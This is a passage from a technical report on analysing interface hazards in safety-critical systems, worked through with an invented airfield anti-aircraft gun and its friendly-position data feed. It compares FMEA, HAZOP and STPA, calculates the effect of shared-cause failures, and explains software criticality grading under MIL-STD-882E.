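4. The custodian resolves the comments, calling a working group meeting if necessary.
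5. Both owners sign, and the custodian sends the revised pages to everyone on the distribution list.

After the custodian proposes how to resolve the comments, participants have two weeks to respond. The project can treat silence as agreement if it has warned them beforehand, which should worry a safety analyst. An overworked airfield office could be counted as agreeing to a slower feed even though nobody there had considered its effect on the gun. For interfaces that can contribute to a death, requiring a written answer would be safer.

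Changes also get harder with time. ECSS, the European body for space standards, says that changing a frozen ICD usually has a major effect on cost or schedule. This gives engineers a reason to agree on an informal workaround and leave the document unchanged. NASA's *Interface Control and Verification* (1997) attributes problems during integration and testing of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft to interface documents that were out of date or incomplete. It recommends having a dedicated ICD engineer, giving proper notice of changes, and not keeping separate in-house and vendor versions.

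### What the documents tend to miss

Some omissions from ICDs are deliberate. BSI's *Space systems subsystems or units to spacecraft interface control document*, a standard for equipment suppliers, leaves performance, functions and resistance to the mechanical stresses of launch to other contract documents. That keeps the ICD short, but an analyst who relied on a similar document for the airfield gun might find nothing about recoil shaking the radar.

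The meaning of a message is harder to specify than its format. If an aircraft does not appear in the friendly-position feed, it could be hostile, or it could be a friendly aircraft that the feed doesn't cover. Both sides can agree on every bit of the message and still disagree about what the absence means. Citing a communications standard may not help, because few such standards define the data they carry, as Lalli and colleagues point out. Reviewers can spot such a disagreement when engineers from the two sides, working only from the ICD, explain the same field differently. The assumptions each side may make about the other's behaviour need a separate record.

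Undefined reference frames cause similar trouble. Lalli and colleagues examine a drawing of an equipment box that astronauts or robots would replace in orbit. The drawing looks complete, but it locates the mounting bolts from a "reference datum for coldplate support structure" that it never defines, so the designer of that structure cannot tell where to put the holes. It also gives unnecessary detail about the bolt holes in the box's own bracket and omits how far the bolts stick out. The feed's altitude field also lacks a defined reference. "Metres" could mean metres above sea level or above the runway, and at an airfield 400 metres above sea level the two differ by that amount. A reviewer can catch this by looking for positions, angles or times without a stated origin.

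An ICD may also give only one set of values for a system that has several modes. During training, the radar might send simulated tracks in the same format as real ones. SAMSO required analysts to consider each component failure in every operating mode, noting that a component with power only during tests can create a hazard only then. A reviewer can check the ICD for missing modes, such as training and maintenance, by comparing it with the operator's manual.

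Designers can easily forget start-up because they tend to picture the system already running. When the gun's computer restarts, its list of friendly aircraft is empty until the first messages arrive, and an empty list could look the same as a sky with no friendly aircraft. The NASA manual includes start-up sequences, shutdown sequences and error recovery in its list of data for checking compatibility. The ICD is incomplete unless it defines what the receiver should do before the first valid message.

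These documents can omit people. The airfield grid includes a console but not its operator, so no cell covers what the operator sees, how long a decision takes or how a tired operator interprets a flashing symbol. A reviewer can check whether every listed connection ends at a piece of equipment. If so, the operator should be added to the diagonal, and the cells linking the operator and the console should list what the operator sees and does.

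Undocumented links are hard to find by reviewing documents alone. If airfield staff routinely telephone the operator to warn of a friendly arrival, the operator may come to depend on those calls, although neither the grid nor any ICD mentions them. Comparing documents can uncover some of these links. ECSS defines an interface identification document, which indexes all the identified interfaces. A reviewer can check this index against the grid and investigate any interface that appears in only one of them. Telephone calls may be missing from both, so someone should also trace the installed cables and watch the crew at work.

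### What model-based tools add

In model-based systems engineering, engineers describe the system in a shared, structured model and produce diagrams from it instead of drawing each one separately. Vitech's *N2 Diagram*, a help page for one current tool, describes a grid filled in from a model of the system's functions and the data they exchange. If an engineer removes a data item from the model, it should also disappear from the grid, so the two are less likely to be inconsistent than separate hand-drawn documents.

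This could help with the problem of outdated paperwork seen on Mars Pathfinder, provided both owners work from the same model. They may not do so at an external interface, where the airfield authority could keep its own records and the gun's builder would then have to copy each change into the model by hand.

The grid only summarises the interfaces. Vitech's *Interface N2 Diagram*, which covers connections between components, describes such diagrams as less technically detailed than block diagrams, with simplicity and clarity as their advantage. Engineers still have to supply the limits and fault behaviour that belong in an ICD.

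Official support for these methods is growing. According to *New Systems Engineering Standard Enhances Defence Programs* (2026), an article by iTeh, which sells standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7:2026 encourages defence programmes to use them. But neither iTeh nor Vitech gives figures comparing how many interface errors or hazards engineers find with and without a model. A model could plausibly reduce contradictions between documents, but the case that it helps engineers find more unintended links is weaker, because the gun-to-radar cell will still be blank if nobody enters recoil in the model.

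## Working through one interface to find its hazards

A filled cell in an N-squared diagram shows that something crosses an interface, but not how it could hurt anyone. An analyst can find that out in seven steps, which bring together duties that the US and British standards spread over several tasks and clauses:

1. State the intended exchange.
2. Apply each failure mode to it.
3. Follow each effect until it reaches a mishap or dies out.
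4. Look for causes on both sides of the interface.
5. Rate the risk.
6. Choose a mitigation.
7. Write the hazard record.

This example uses the cell in which friendly positions pass from the airfield's data feed to the gun's fire-control computer. The hazard is "friendly aircraft classed as hostile", a mistake that crews have made in real friendly-fire incidents. The design details and all the numbers are invented.

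### The exchange and the mishap

The interface control document gives the format, rate and latency of the position messages, but the analyst also needs to know what the computer does with them. Suppose the computer compares each radar track with the positions in the feed, while the radar sends the aircraft a coded question. If the track matches a position, or the aircraft's transponder returns the right reply, the console shows a friendly symbol. If neither happens, the console shows a hostile symbol and the operator may order the gun to fire.

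In the intended exchange, the computer receives the position of every friendly aircraft in range, no more than two seconds old, and uses it to stop the console from showing that aircraft as hostile. Including the word "every" is useful because someone then has to check whether the feed covers all friendly aircraft. It may leave out helicopters that fly from a nearby hospital.

The gun's existing list of mishaps is a good place to start at the other end of the chain. Redmond (2007) argues in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* that connecting systems adds no new source of energy, so it creates no new mishaps, only new routes to the mishaps each system could already cause. The gun could always destroy a friendly aircraft, but once the feed is connected, an event at the airfield can cause it to do so. The rule has limits in practice. A map display has no dangerous energy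 of its own, so an analyst who lists only the mishaps of the display and the mine-clearing vehicle could overlook the truck that follows the map onto a mine.

### Applying the failure modes

The first four failure modes in the table below are the command faults that the Department of Defense names in Task 202. Degraded performance comes from Tasks 204 and 205, and wrong order comes from Task 208. A position message is data rather than a command, so the analyst has to work out what each failure mode means for it.

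| Failure mode | What happens on the feed | Effect in the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | A position arrives for an aircraft that is not there | A hostile aircraft at that spot gets a friendly symbol |
| Failure to send | No position arrives for one friendly aircraft | Its track has no match |
| Untimely | A position arrives six seconds late | At 200 metres per second it lies 1,200 metres behind the track, so there is no match |
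| Wrong magnitude | The altitude is 400 metres out | No match |
| Degraded | Positions arrive every ten seconds instead of every second | The match holds in straight flight and fails in a turn |
| Out of sequence | An older position arrives after a newer one | The computer moves the aircraft back along its path and briefly loses the match |

An inadvertent message endangers the airfield rather than the friendly aircraft, so it needs a separate record. The other five faults remove the feed's identification, so only the transponder reply prevents the console from displaying a hostile symbol.

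How much a failure mode matters depends on the message it affects. Losing a "hold fire" message on the link from console to computer can harm a friendly aircraft, while losing an "engage" message cannot.

Each fault may start on either side of the interface. An aircraft's position may be missing because the transponder is dead, the airfield's server is overloaded or a controller deleted the wrong aircraft. The airfield may also send the position on time, only for the gun computer to discard it as stale because the computer's clock runs six seconds fast. An airfield engineer watching the outgoing messages would find nothing wrong in that case.

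The Ministry of Defence requires a contractor to identify failure modes that might contribute to a hazard in its own system or in any known system that interfaces with it. Under a contract with that clause, the feed's supplier could not dismiss a dropped position just because it would harm nobody at the airfield. The contractor must also identify observable signs that could trigger a mitigation. The computer can detect when the whole feed goes silent, but not when the feed omits an aircraft the computer never knew about.

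### Harm when nothing has failed

Some interface hazards arise without any fault. In clause 9.1.6, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to consider "the undesired impact of normal functions", and describes this as especially important for those who integrate systems. It explains in a later note that a function that is harmless in one setting can become hazardous in another.

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes two such cases. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which were normal and expected. The onboard software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. In the other case, a US Navy pilot on a ferry flight carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying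 to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. Because an antenna stood between the dummy and the target, the software fired a live missile instead.

Something similar could happen at the airfield. Suppose controllers remove an aircraft from the feed once they have cleared it to land, and the crew's landing checklist includes switching off the transponder. Both practices are sensible, but if the pilot then abandons the landing and climbs away over the gun, the console shows a hostile aircraft flying low over the runway until someone restores the entry or switches the transponder back on.

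An analyst could work through every item in the table of failure modes without finding this case. A simple remedy is to add a row that assumes everything works as specified, and to fill it in for different situations, such as abandoned landings, training exercises and visiting aircraft.

### Three ways to prompt the search

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure upwards to its effect on the system. At this interface the components include the feed's server, the data radio and the computer's receiver card, each of which might stop, freeze or send meaningless data. The method suits hardware whose manufacturer publishes failure rates. The Ministry of Defence notes that an FMEA backed by such rates can show that a design meets a numerical target.

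FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, and it does not easily account for the abandoned landing. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, goes further and says the idea that accidents result from component failures is obsolete. That claim is too strong for the airfield, where transponders still break, but she is right that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system.

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) starts from what flows between the parts. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, where a team combines a guide word with a measurable quantity to produce a deviation. "None" plus "flow" gives "no flow" of coolant, for instance. For software and system interfaces, Redmond reproduces 13 guide words from a 1997 paper by Reese and Leveson. Several match the US failure modes, such as "omission", "commission", "early" and "late". Others add something:

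- "Part of" suggests a position that arrives without its altitude.
- "As well as" suggests two entries for one aircraft, the second of which could match a hostile track.
- "Coarse incorrect" suggests a position 3,000 kilometres away, which the computer can reject with a simple range check.
- "Subtle incorrect" suggests a position 600 metres out, which is plausible enough to pass that check.

According to Redmond, HAZOP takes considerable time, depends on a good choice of guide words and does not consider several failures at once. The last weakness is serious for the gun. A team could rate "no position" as minor because the transponder still answers, and rate "no reply" as minor because the feed still works, without considering what happens if both fail.

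To get round this, Redmond proposes that the analyst apply the guide words to every input of each system and record which failed inputs, alone or together, lead to a mishap or a failed output. The analyst then applies the same words to each system's outputs to find which internal failures could spoil them. Finally, the analyst starts at a mishap and works backwards through the network, joining one system's failed output to the next system's failed input. For the gun, "no position" and "no reply" would together lead to the mishap, and a dead transponder would lead to both. The method relies on consistent names, because the analyst may miss a connection if one team writes "target location" and another writes "location of target".

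Redmond also defines "interface hazard" more narrowly than this report does. He uses the term only for a failure or partial performance that one system passes to another. If the receiver interprets a message differently from how the sender meant it, he calls that an "interoperability hazard." By his definitions, a mismatch over whether altitude is measured from sea level or from the runway is an interoperability hazard.

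In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst draws the system as a set of loops in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback, then looks for the conditions that make each command unsafe. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components as well as from component failures.

Friendly positions are feedback, so the analyst would begin with the operator's "engage" command, which is unsafe if the target is friendly. The analyst would then look for reasons an operator might give it anyway, tracing the command back to the hostile symbol and then to the two missing identifications, which both appear in the same chain. The abandoned landing also fits, because the chain does not require anything to fail.

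| Method | Starting point | Finds at this interface | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each component | Dead receiver or frozen server, with a failure rate | The abandoned landing; two faults together |
| HAZOP | Each item of data | Late, partial or subtly wrong positions | Two faults together; anything the guide words do not suggest |
| STPA | Each command | "Engage" given when both identifications are missing, for whatever reason | Message details left off the diagram; it supplies no probabilities |

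The British standard allows all three. Its notes suggest FMEA as one option and accept STPA, with the caveat that STPA's "unsafe control actions" may not correspond exactly to failure modes. A contractor who uses STPA has to show in the safety case that the work meets the standard's intent.

### The missile defence assessment

*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the US Missile Defense Agency applied a method based on STPA to a much larger set of connections. The agency was joining early warning radars, ship-based sensors, command systems and ground-based interceptors into one Ballistic Missile Defense System. Several of these had begun as independent programmes with their own safety work, but connecting them added risk. The assessment came late enough that design changes were hard to make.

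The analysts first reviewed the known hazards and the safety requirements meant to control them. From interface specifications, design documents and user manuals they then drew a diagram of which component controlled which, and what feedback returned. For each command, they filled in a worksheet on what would happen if the command:

- was missing;
- was incorrect or unsafe;
- came too early, too late or out of sequence;
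- stopped too soon.

The analysts also used the worksheets to look for commands that should have existed between two components but did not. At this stage they considered only the harm a bad command might do. They then searched the requirements, design and verification documents to see whether the system as built could produce it, and recommended changes where the protection was inadequate.

The published example is a fictional interceptor system whose fire-control computer sends a "fire enable" command, after which the launch station will accept instructions to launch. If the command is missing, nothing launches, which may be a military problem. If it is late, the station starts processing a launch later. Neither fault contributes to an inadvertent launch. If the command arrives when it should not, or in the wrong order relative to "fire disable", the station could be ready to launch when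 nobody intends it to be. "Stopped too soon" does not apply, because the command is a single message.

Pereira and colleagues then trace two ways a wrong "fire enable" could occur. The computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators choose the rules that make a track inactive, such as a period without radar contact or a confirmed intercept. If an operator switches off all the rules, old tracks stay active forever, so an accidental "weapons free" enables firing even with no threat in the sky. The second way involves tests with a simulated interceptor. The launch station reports whether it is connected to a simulator or a live missile, but the report arrives after a short delay, during which a command meant for the simulator could reach a live launch station.

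Pereira and colleagues emphasise that every component in both cases was working as intended. But the first case depends on an operator entering "weapons free" by accident, and an analyst who treats people as components, as the US standard requires, could call that a failure. STPA's contribution is finding the odd combination of settings that makes the slip dangerous.

Pereira and colleagues report much less about the real system. They say the assessment covered two configurations, gave managers a sound basis for accepting risk and helped them plan mitigations, but they do not say how many hazards it found or list those that earlier analyses had missed. One of the three authors was the missile defence system's safety officer and the other two worked for Safeware Engineering, a safety engineering company, so this is also a favourable account by people who took part. The account is reasonable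 evidence that analysts can apply the method to a very large set of connected systems, but weak evidence that the method finds more hazards than another would.

They also value the method's clear stopping point, which comes when the analysts have examined every command. But this guarantees only that the analysis covers what is in the diagram. Pereira and colleagues tell engineers to leave out irrelevant protocol detail, and someone diagramming the airfield feed might reasonably omit the time stamp, the field that exposes a six-second clock error.

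### Comparing the methods

In slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, Leveson claims that a systems approach allows methods that are more powerful than traditional ones, cost "orders of magnitude" less and comply with MIL-STD-882E. The compliance claim is plausible because Tasks 204 and 205 let a contractor propose a technique for the programme manager to approve. Testing the other two claims would require a controlled comparison in which teams of similar skill spend the same hours on the same interface with different methods.

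The missile defence assessment was not a comparison of this kind, as Pereira and colleagues describe no parallel analysis by FMEA or HAZOP. Redmond applied his own technique to the same system, using software he developed to demonstrate the technique. But he looked only for interface hazards, while the agency's assessment covered the system's hazards more broadly, so comparing the two sets of results would not be a fair test either.

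Even a well-run comparison would be open to objections. If teams were scored on the number of hazards they found, a team that recorded the five ways of losing a friendly position as five hazards would look five times as productive as one that recorded them as one hazard with five causes. Nobody has a complete list of the true hazards to mark the teams against. Using a past accident as the answer key solves that problem, but the choice of accident can decide the winner, since the Mars lander favours STPA and a broken relay would favour FMEA.

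The analysts' skill is also hard to separate from the method. Pereira and colleagues criticise fault tree analysis, which works down from a mishap to its causes, for depending on the analyst's experience and insight. Drawing a control diagram depends on the same qualities, because the analyst has to decide what to include.

The methods are probably worth combining for an interface that can contribute to a death. For the airfield gun, an analyst could start by applying STPA to "engage", then go through the position message field by field with HAZOP guide words, and use FMEA for the hardware failure rates.

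### When two protections share a cause

The example has two protections, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Suppose the feed misses a friendly aircraft on 2% of passes and the transponder reply fails on 1%. If the two are independent, both fail on

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

of passes, or one in 5,000.

But they aren't independent, because the airfield gets some of its positions from the transponders. Suppose a shared cause, such as a dead transponder or an abandoned landing, removes both identifications on 0.1% of passes. The totals of 2% and 1% already include those passes, which leaves 1.9% for the feed's separate failures and 0.9% for the reply's. The combined figure is now about

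0.001 + (0.019 × 0.009) = 0.00117,

or one pass in 850. That is roughly six times the first estimate, although neither identification has become less reliable when measured alone.

The shared cause accounts for about 85% of the total, so the engineers should spend money on reducing it first. Halving it would reduce the combined figure from 0.00117 to 0.00067, whereas halving the feed's separate failures would reduce the figure only to 0.00109.

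Testing can easily miss the difference. In 1,000 recorded passes, an analyst would expect 0.2 double failures if the two failures were independent and 1.2 if they were not, and chance alone could hide a difference that small. In 10,000 passes, the expected counts are 2 and 12, which are much easier to tell apart. An airfield with little traffic may take years to record that many passes, so the analyst should look for shared causes in the design rather than wait for the data.

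### Rating the risk and choosing a mitigation

Losing both identifications leads to a mishap only if the aircraft is in range, the operator orders the gun to fire, and the shells hit. Suppose all this happens on one in 500 of the passes with no identification, and that friendly aircraft pass the gun 2,000 times in its service life.

| Assumption | Double failures per pass | Shootdowns per gun lifetime | Risk |
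|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 1D, Serious |
| Shared cause included | 0.00117 | 0.0047 | 1C, High |

An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would therefore assign the hazard the wrong risk level. The least reliable number is the 1-in-500 estimate, which depends on how operators behave under stress. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record the assumptions, data and judgements behind an estimate so that a reviewer can reconstruct it. The estimate leaves out errors in the classification software, which the US standard grades separately.

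The army could eliminate the hazard only by moving the gun or stopping friendly flights, and neither is practical. Two design changes look more promising.

The airfield could also track aircraft with its own radar, so that an aircraft with a dead transponder would stay in the feed. If this cut the shared cause to 0.01% of passes, double failures would fall to 0.00027 per pass and shootdowns to 0.0011 per lifetime. That is still just inside band C, so the risk would stay High.

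The gun's builder could also change the rule that turns missing information into a hostile symbol. If both identifications were missing, the console would show "unknown", and the gun would not fire at an unknown aircraft until the operator had confirmed a positive sign of attack. If this reduced shootdowns to one in 5,000 unidentified passes, it would lower the risk to Serious even if the airfield changed nothing. But the tenfold improvement is a guess about human behaviour, so it makes sense to ask for both changes, which together would give about 0.00011 shootdowns per lifetime.

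The new rule could delay fire against a real attacker. Task 205 requires the contractor to determine whether mitigations have introduced new hazards, so the delay needs its own analysis and record.

### The hazard record

The record below follows Task 106, an optional task that lists more fields than the minimum in Section 4. Its fields include the software version the hazard applies to, the people responsible for action and a log of changes. The record adds an interface field to those in Task 106.

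| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Friendly aircraft classed as hostile |
| Interface (added) | Airfield feed to fire-control computer; see also transponder to radar |
| System and subsystem | Airfield gun; fire-control computer |
| Applicability | Gun software 2.1 with feed software 5.0 |
| Requirements | Classification rule in the gun specification; position message in the interface control document |
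| Mode | Live operation |
| Causal factors, airfield side | Dead transponder removes both identifications; controller removes an aircraft that then abandons its landing with its transponder off; position missing or more than two seconds late |
| Causal factors, gun side | Computer clock error; altitude measured from a different level; rule that treats missing identification as hostile |
| Effects | Console shows a hostile symbol and the operator may order the gun to fire |
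| Mishap | Gun shoots down a friendly aircraft |
| Initial risk | 1C, High: 0.0047 per gun lifetime |
| Target risk | 1D, Serious: 0.00011 per gun lifetime |
| Event risk | Live-fire trial not yet assessed; no friendly flights in range until it is |
| Mitigations identified | Airfield radar as a second source; "unknown" symbol with firing blocked; alarm when the feed goes silent; telephone warning of abandoned landings |
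| Mitigations selected | Second source in feed software 5.1; "unknown" symbol and firing block in gun software 2.2; alarm in gun software 2.2 |
| Status | Open |
| Verification and validation | Fly a test aircraft with its transponder off and the gun unloaded; repeat with an abandoned landing; compare recorded passes with the predicted rate of double failures |
| Action | Gun software lead; airfield systems manager |
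| Risk acceptance | None yet |
| Log | Opened at 1D; raised to 1C after the analyst found the shared cause |

The airfield systems manager has work to do under this record but may never see it. The Department of Defense guarantees the contractor and the government access to the tracking system, but not necessarily an airfield authority outside the programme. The gun's programme office would have to send the manager the record, preferably before the airfield changes its landing checklist.

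## Grading software that commands or informs across an interface

The risk estimate for the airfield gun left out errors in its classification software, which MIL-STD-882E handles separately. Engineers grade each software function by how severe a mishap it could contribute to and how much control it has over the hazard. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the function needs.

### Why software has no failure rate

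Relays wear out, and a manufacturer who tests thousands of them can state how often one fails. Software doesn't wear out, but a defect in it produces the wrong result whenever the conditions that expose it occur, and is otherwise invisible. Suppose the airfield's data feed drops any aircraft whose identity code has more than six characters. The resident squadron's codes have six, so the feed runs for eight years without dropping an aircraft for this reason, and an engineer using those records would calculate a failure rate of zero. Then a visiting squadron arrives with seven-character codes, and the feed omits all of its aircraft.

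The Department of Defense gives a similar reason in paragraph 4.4. Most software is specific to its application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability the way they do for hardware.

Testing can set an upper limit on the failure probability, but not a very useful one. If a function fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean uses an engineer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. The 2,000 friendly passes in the gun's service life would support a claim of no better than one failure in about 670 passes. A claim of one in a million would need three million clean passes, all representative of future traffic. Strictly, the count would restart whenever someone changed the code.

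Under the standard, an assessment "cannot rely solely" on severity and probability. A programme with good data can still use them, but it must also grade the software.

This approach is older than the current edition. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, show that the drafters reinstated a software criticality matrix in mid-2004, in their first attempt at edition E.

### Five degrees of control

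A software control category describes what a function can do in its setting, not how well its code is written. The definitions apply "safety-critical" to Catastrophic or Critical mishaps, "safety-related" to Marginal or Negligible ones, and "safety-significant" to any of the four.

| Category | Software that commands | Software that informs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention before the mishap | No separate entry |
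| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene | Displays information that calls for an immediate, predetermined action by the operator; a fault or delay allows the mishap |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with redundant, independent protection for each defined hazardous condition | Generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several redundant, independent protections for each hazardous condition |
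| 4 Influential | No separate entry | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not require operator action |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no authority over safety-significant hardware | Neither provides nor carries safety-significant or time-sensitive data |

For unmanned systems, the "control entity" can be a human, software, or logic built into a device, according to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by software safety specialists from the US armed services. A supplier can therefore claim category 3 for one program because a second program has to complete its commands. An assessor should then ask whether both programs depend on the same data.

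The right-hand column is the important one for many interfaces. The airfield feed supplies a safety-significant position, which is enough to rule out category 5, even though the feed cannot aim or fire anything and its supplier might think of it as just a database.

Software that only carries the position also has a safety impact. Suppose a small relay program at the airfield forwards each message to the gun without reading it. The relay can't be category 5, because that entry excludes software that transports safety-significant data. None of the other entries mentions transport, so the engineer has to infer a category. A reasonable approach is to start with the category of the information the relay carries, and choose a less stringent one only if the receiver can detect the relay's errors independently. For example, sequence numbers would let the gun's computer detect a missing message.

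### The matrix and the work it requires

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index (SwCI), which is the number in each cell of this matrix.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
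| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Department of Defense warns that the matrix does not assess risk, although it looks like the risk matrix. SwCI 1 means that the function needs more analysis and testing before anyone can judge its contribution to risk, not that the design is unacceptable. Each index has a minimum set of level of rigor (LOR) tasks, and Table VI of the standard sets out what happens if a programme does not specify or finish them.

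| Index | Minimum LOR tasks | Contribution to risk if the tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| SwCI 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| SwCI 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| SwCI 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
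| SwCI 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the function as "Not Safety" | Not applicable |

Each kind of work might help find the seven-character defect. Someone analysing the requirements could ask whether the specification covers visiting aircraft. Analysing the architecture could show that every friendly position passes through one identity table, and analysing the design could show that the table holds only six characters. If the design document omitted the field length, someone reading the code would still find it. At SwCI 4 the only safeguard is testing, and a tester who used the resident squadron's codes would miss the defect.

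When tasks are missing, the programme manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk, and must document the decision. If the feed is SwCI 1 and nobody has analysed its code, its contribution to risk is High, even if it has passed every test and no one has found a defect. The gun's programme could then have a hazard calculated as Serious and a High software contribution that needs separate acceptance.

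The tasks may reveal a defect that the programme cannot fix immediately. Appendix B of the standard, which is guidance only, includes example criteria for rating the risk from such a defect. For a Catastrophic or Critical hazard, the rating depends mostly on how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent the defect from causing the mishap. The risk is High if there are none, Serious if there is one, Medium if there are two and Low if there are three. A defect that drops a friendly position would be Serious if the transponder reply were the only remaining protection, and High if the same fault had also stopped the transponder from replying.

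### An old feed with a new use

Suppose the airfield builds its feed to advise pilots about nearby traffic, while controllers keep the aircraft apart with their own radar and radio calls. The airfield authority judges that a wrong position could at worst cause an unnecessary turn that bruises a passenger badly enough to miss a day's work. The feed is therefore in software control category 4 with a severity of Marginal, which gives SwCI 4, and its developers have to do only safety-specific testing.

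Years later the army connects the feed to the gun without changing the feed's code. A missing position can now contribute to a pilot's death, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the transponder reply is an independent way of identifying the aircraft, the gun's engineers can argue for category 3, which gives SwCI 2. But a dead transponder can remove both identifications, and this shared cause accounted for most of the double failures in the earlier calculation. If the argument for independence fails, category 2 fits better and the feed becomes SwCI 1.

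Paragraph 4.4.1a of the standard, which covers older software in a system of systems, applies here. It advises engineers to re-evaluate the software's control category and check whether the software could contribute to the larger system's mishaps through its functional and physical interfaces. For the feed, the functional interface is the use of positions to withhold a hostile symbol, and the physical interface is the data radio.

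Both halves of that advice are necessary, because changing the category alone can leave the index where it was:

| What the engineer reconsiders | Severity | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the original grade stands | Marginal | 4 | SwCI 4 |
| Category only | Marginal | 3 | SwCI 4 |
| Severity only | Catastrophic | 4 | SwCI 3 |
| Both, with independent identification | Catastrophic | 3 | SwCI 2 |
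| Both, after finding the shared cause | Catastrophic | 2 | SwCI 1 |

An engineer who read only the sentence about categories could reconsider the feed conscientiously and still conclude that it needed no further work.

Moving from SwCI 4 to SwCI 1 is expensive for old software. The airfield authority would need to analyse requirements, architecture, design and code that may not have been documented for this purpose by the developers, some of whom will have left. It might also see little reason to do this, since the feed works well for traffic advice.

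The gun's engineers could instead try to reduce the feed's control over the hazard. Adding the airfield's own radar as a second source would deal with dead transponders but not with abandoned landings. The airfield would also have to change its landing practices before the claim of independence was convincing. Even then, going from SwCI 1 to SwCI 2 removes only the code analysis requirement. Blocking fire at "unknown" aircraft also helps, but the block is new safety-critical software and needs its own grade.

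In Appendix B, the Department of Defense suggests that grading could give the owners of connected systems "common ground" on acceptable risk. That could work here only if the airfield authority accepts that the severity grade of its feed depends on the gun.

### Turning the index into a work plan

The matrix describes each LOR task in one line, which is too little detail for a contract. According to NDIA slides on the Joint Services guide, the standard doesn't specify the detailed tasks, documents or evidence for each level. The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) has these details, but not in one place. The guide collects them in a single table, which lists the tasks, who is responsible for each, the levels at which it applies and what it should produce.

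Some work comes before any level applies. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities require a preliminary hazard analysis and a functional hazard analysis regardless of the index, because engineers cannot assign an index without knowing the function and the harm it might do. Later tasks are more specific. For the feed, they might look like this:

| Task in the guide | What it could involve for the feed |
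|---|---|
| Functional hazard analysis | Identify "report friendly positions" as a safety-significant function and assign its index |
| Requirements review | Check that the requirements cover visiting aircraft and abandoned landings |
| Code-level analysis | Select the functions and modules to examine, set objectives, and analyse the level 1 software |
| Test planning | Write cases for missing, late and out-of-order positions |
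| Test monitoring | Follow defects and their corrections, then review the final results |
| Life-cycle support | Analyse and retest any changed function at its assigned level |

The buyer and developer can tailor the table if both approve the result. The authors recommend changing the level at which a task applies but not its wording. In their example, a programme with a tight schedule and an unusually large number of safety-related requirements might review only the safety-critical ones. They acknowledge that budgets and schedules influence such choices, but warn that these choices are likely to increase safety risk. They also want the people who write and test the software to help define the tasks, because those people will do much of the work.

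NATO's guidance on software safety for weapons, Allied Ordnance Publication 52 (AOP-52), covers the design and assessment of "munitions-related computing systems", which would include the gun's fire-control computer. Edition 1 dates from December 2008, according to NDIA slides on how the Department of Defense prepared edition E of its system safety standard. The Department refers programmes to AOP-52 and the joint handbook for tasks to include in their software development and test plans. The suggestions in the standard's own Appendix B include testing safety-significant interfaces, testing with out-of-bounds values, and checking the inputs and outputs of off-the-shelf products. A tester could send an impossible altitude or a seven-character code through the feed and watch what appears on the gun's console.

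The latest edition of the Joint Services guide appears to be Revision B, from March 2018. A review by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute led the authors to revise the section on code analysis for that edition. They do not appear to have published a supplement on AI.

Mutuel (2024) reported in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command was updating its software safety regulation to cover AI. The changes include how software control is judged and how the level of rigor (LOR) is chosen. Mutuel also listed AI and machine learning among the planned subjects of MIL-STD-882F, although that edition's contents could still change.

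### Whether more rigor prevents dangerous failures

The main criticism of LOR is that little evidence connects it to fewer dangerous failures. Developers can complete a code review and still not know how many dangerous defects remain in the code. John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, raised this problem in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) and argued for relying more on evidence about the software itself. A US National Research Council committee took a similar position in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007). It wanted developers to make explicit claims about how their software would behave and to support those claims directly, because following a process was not enough.

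The Department of Defense claims only that completing the tasks increases confidence in the software and that the likelihood of a software contribution to a mishap "may be reduced". The Joint Services document calls its tasks peer-reviewed best practices, which is a claim about expert agreement. Neither document gives data on, for instance, how many more dangerous failures occur in SwCI 2 software than in similar software whose code has been analysed.

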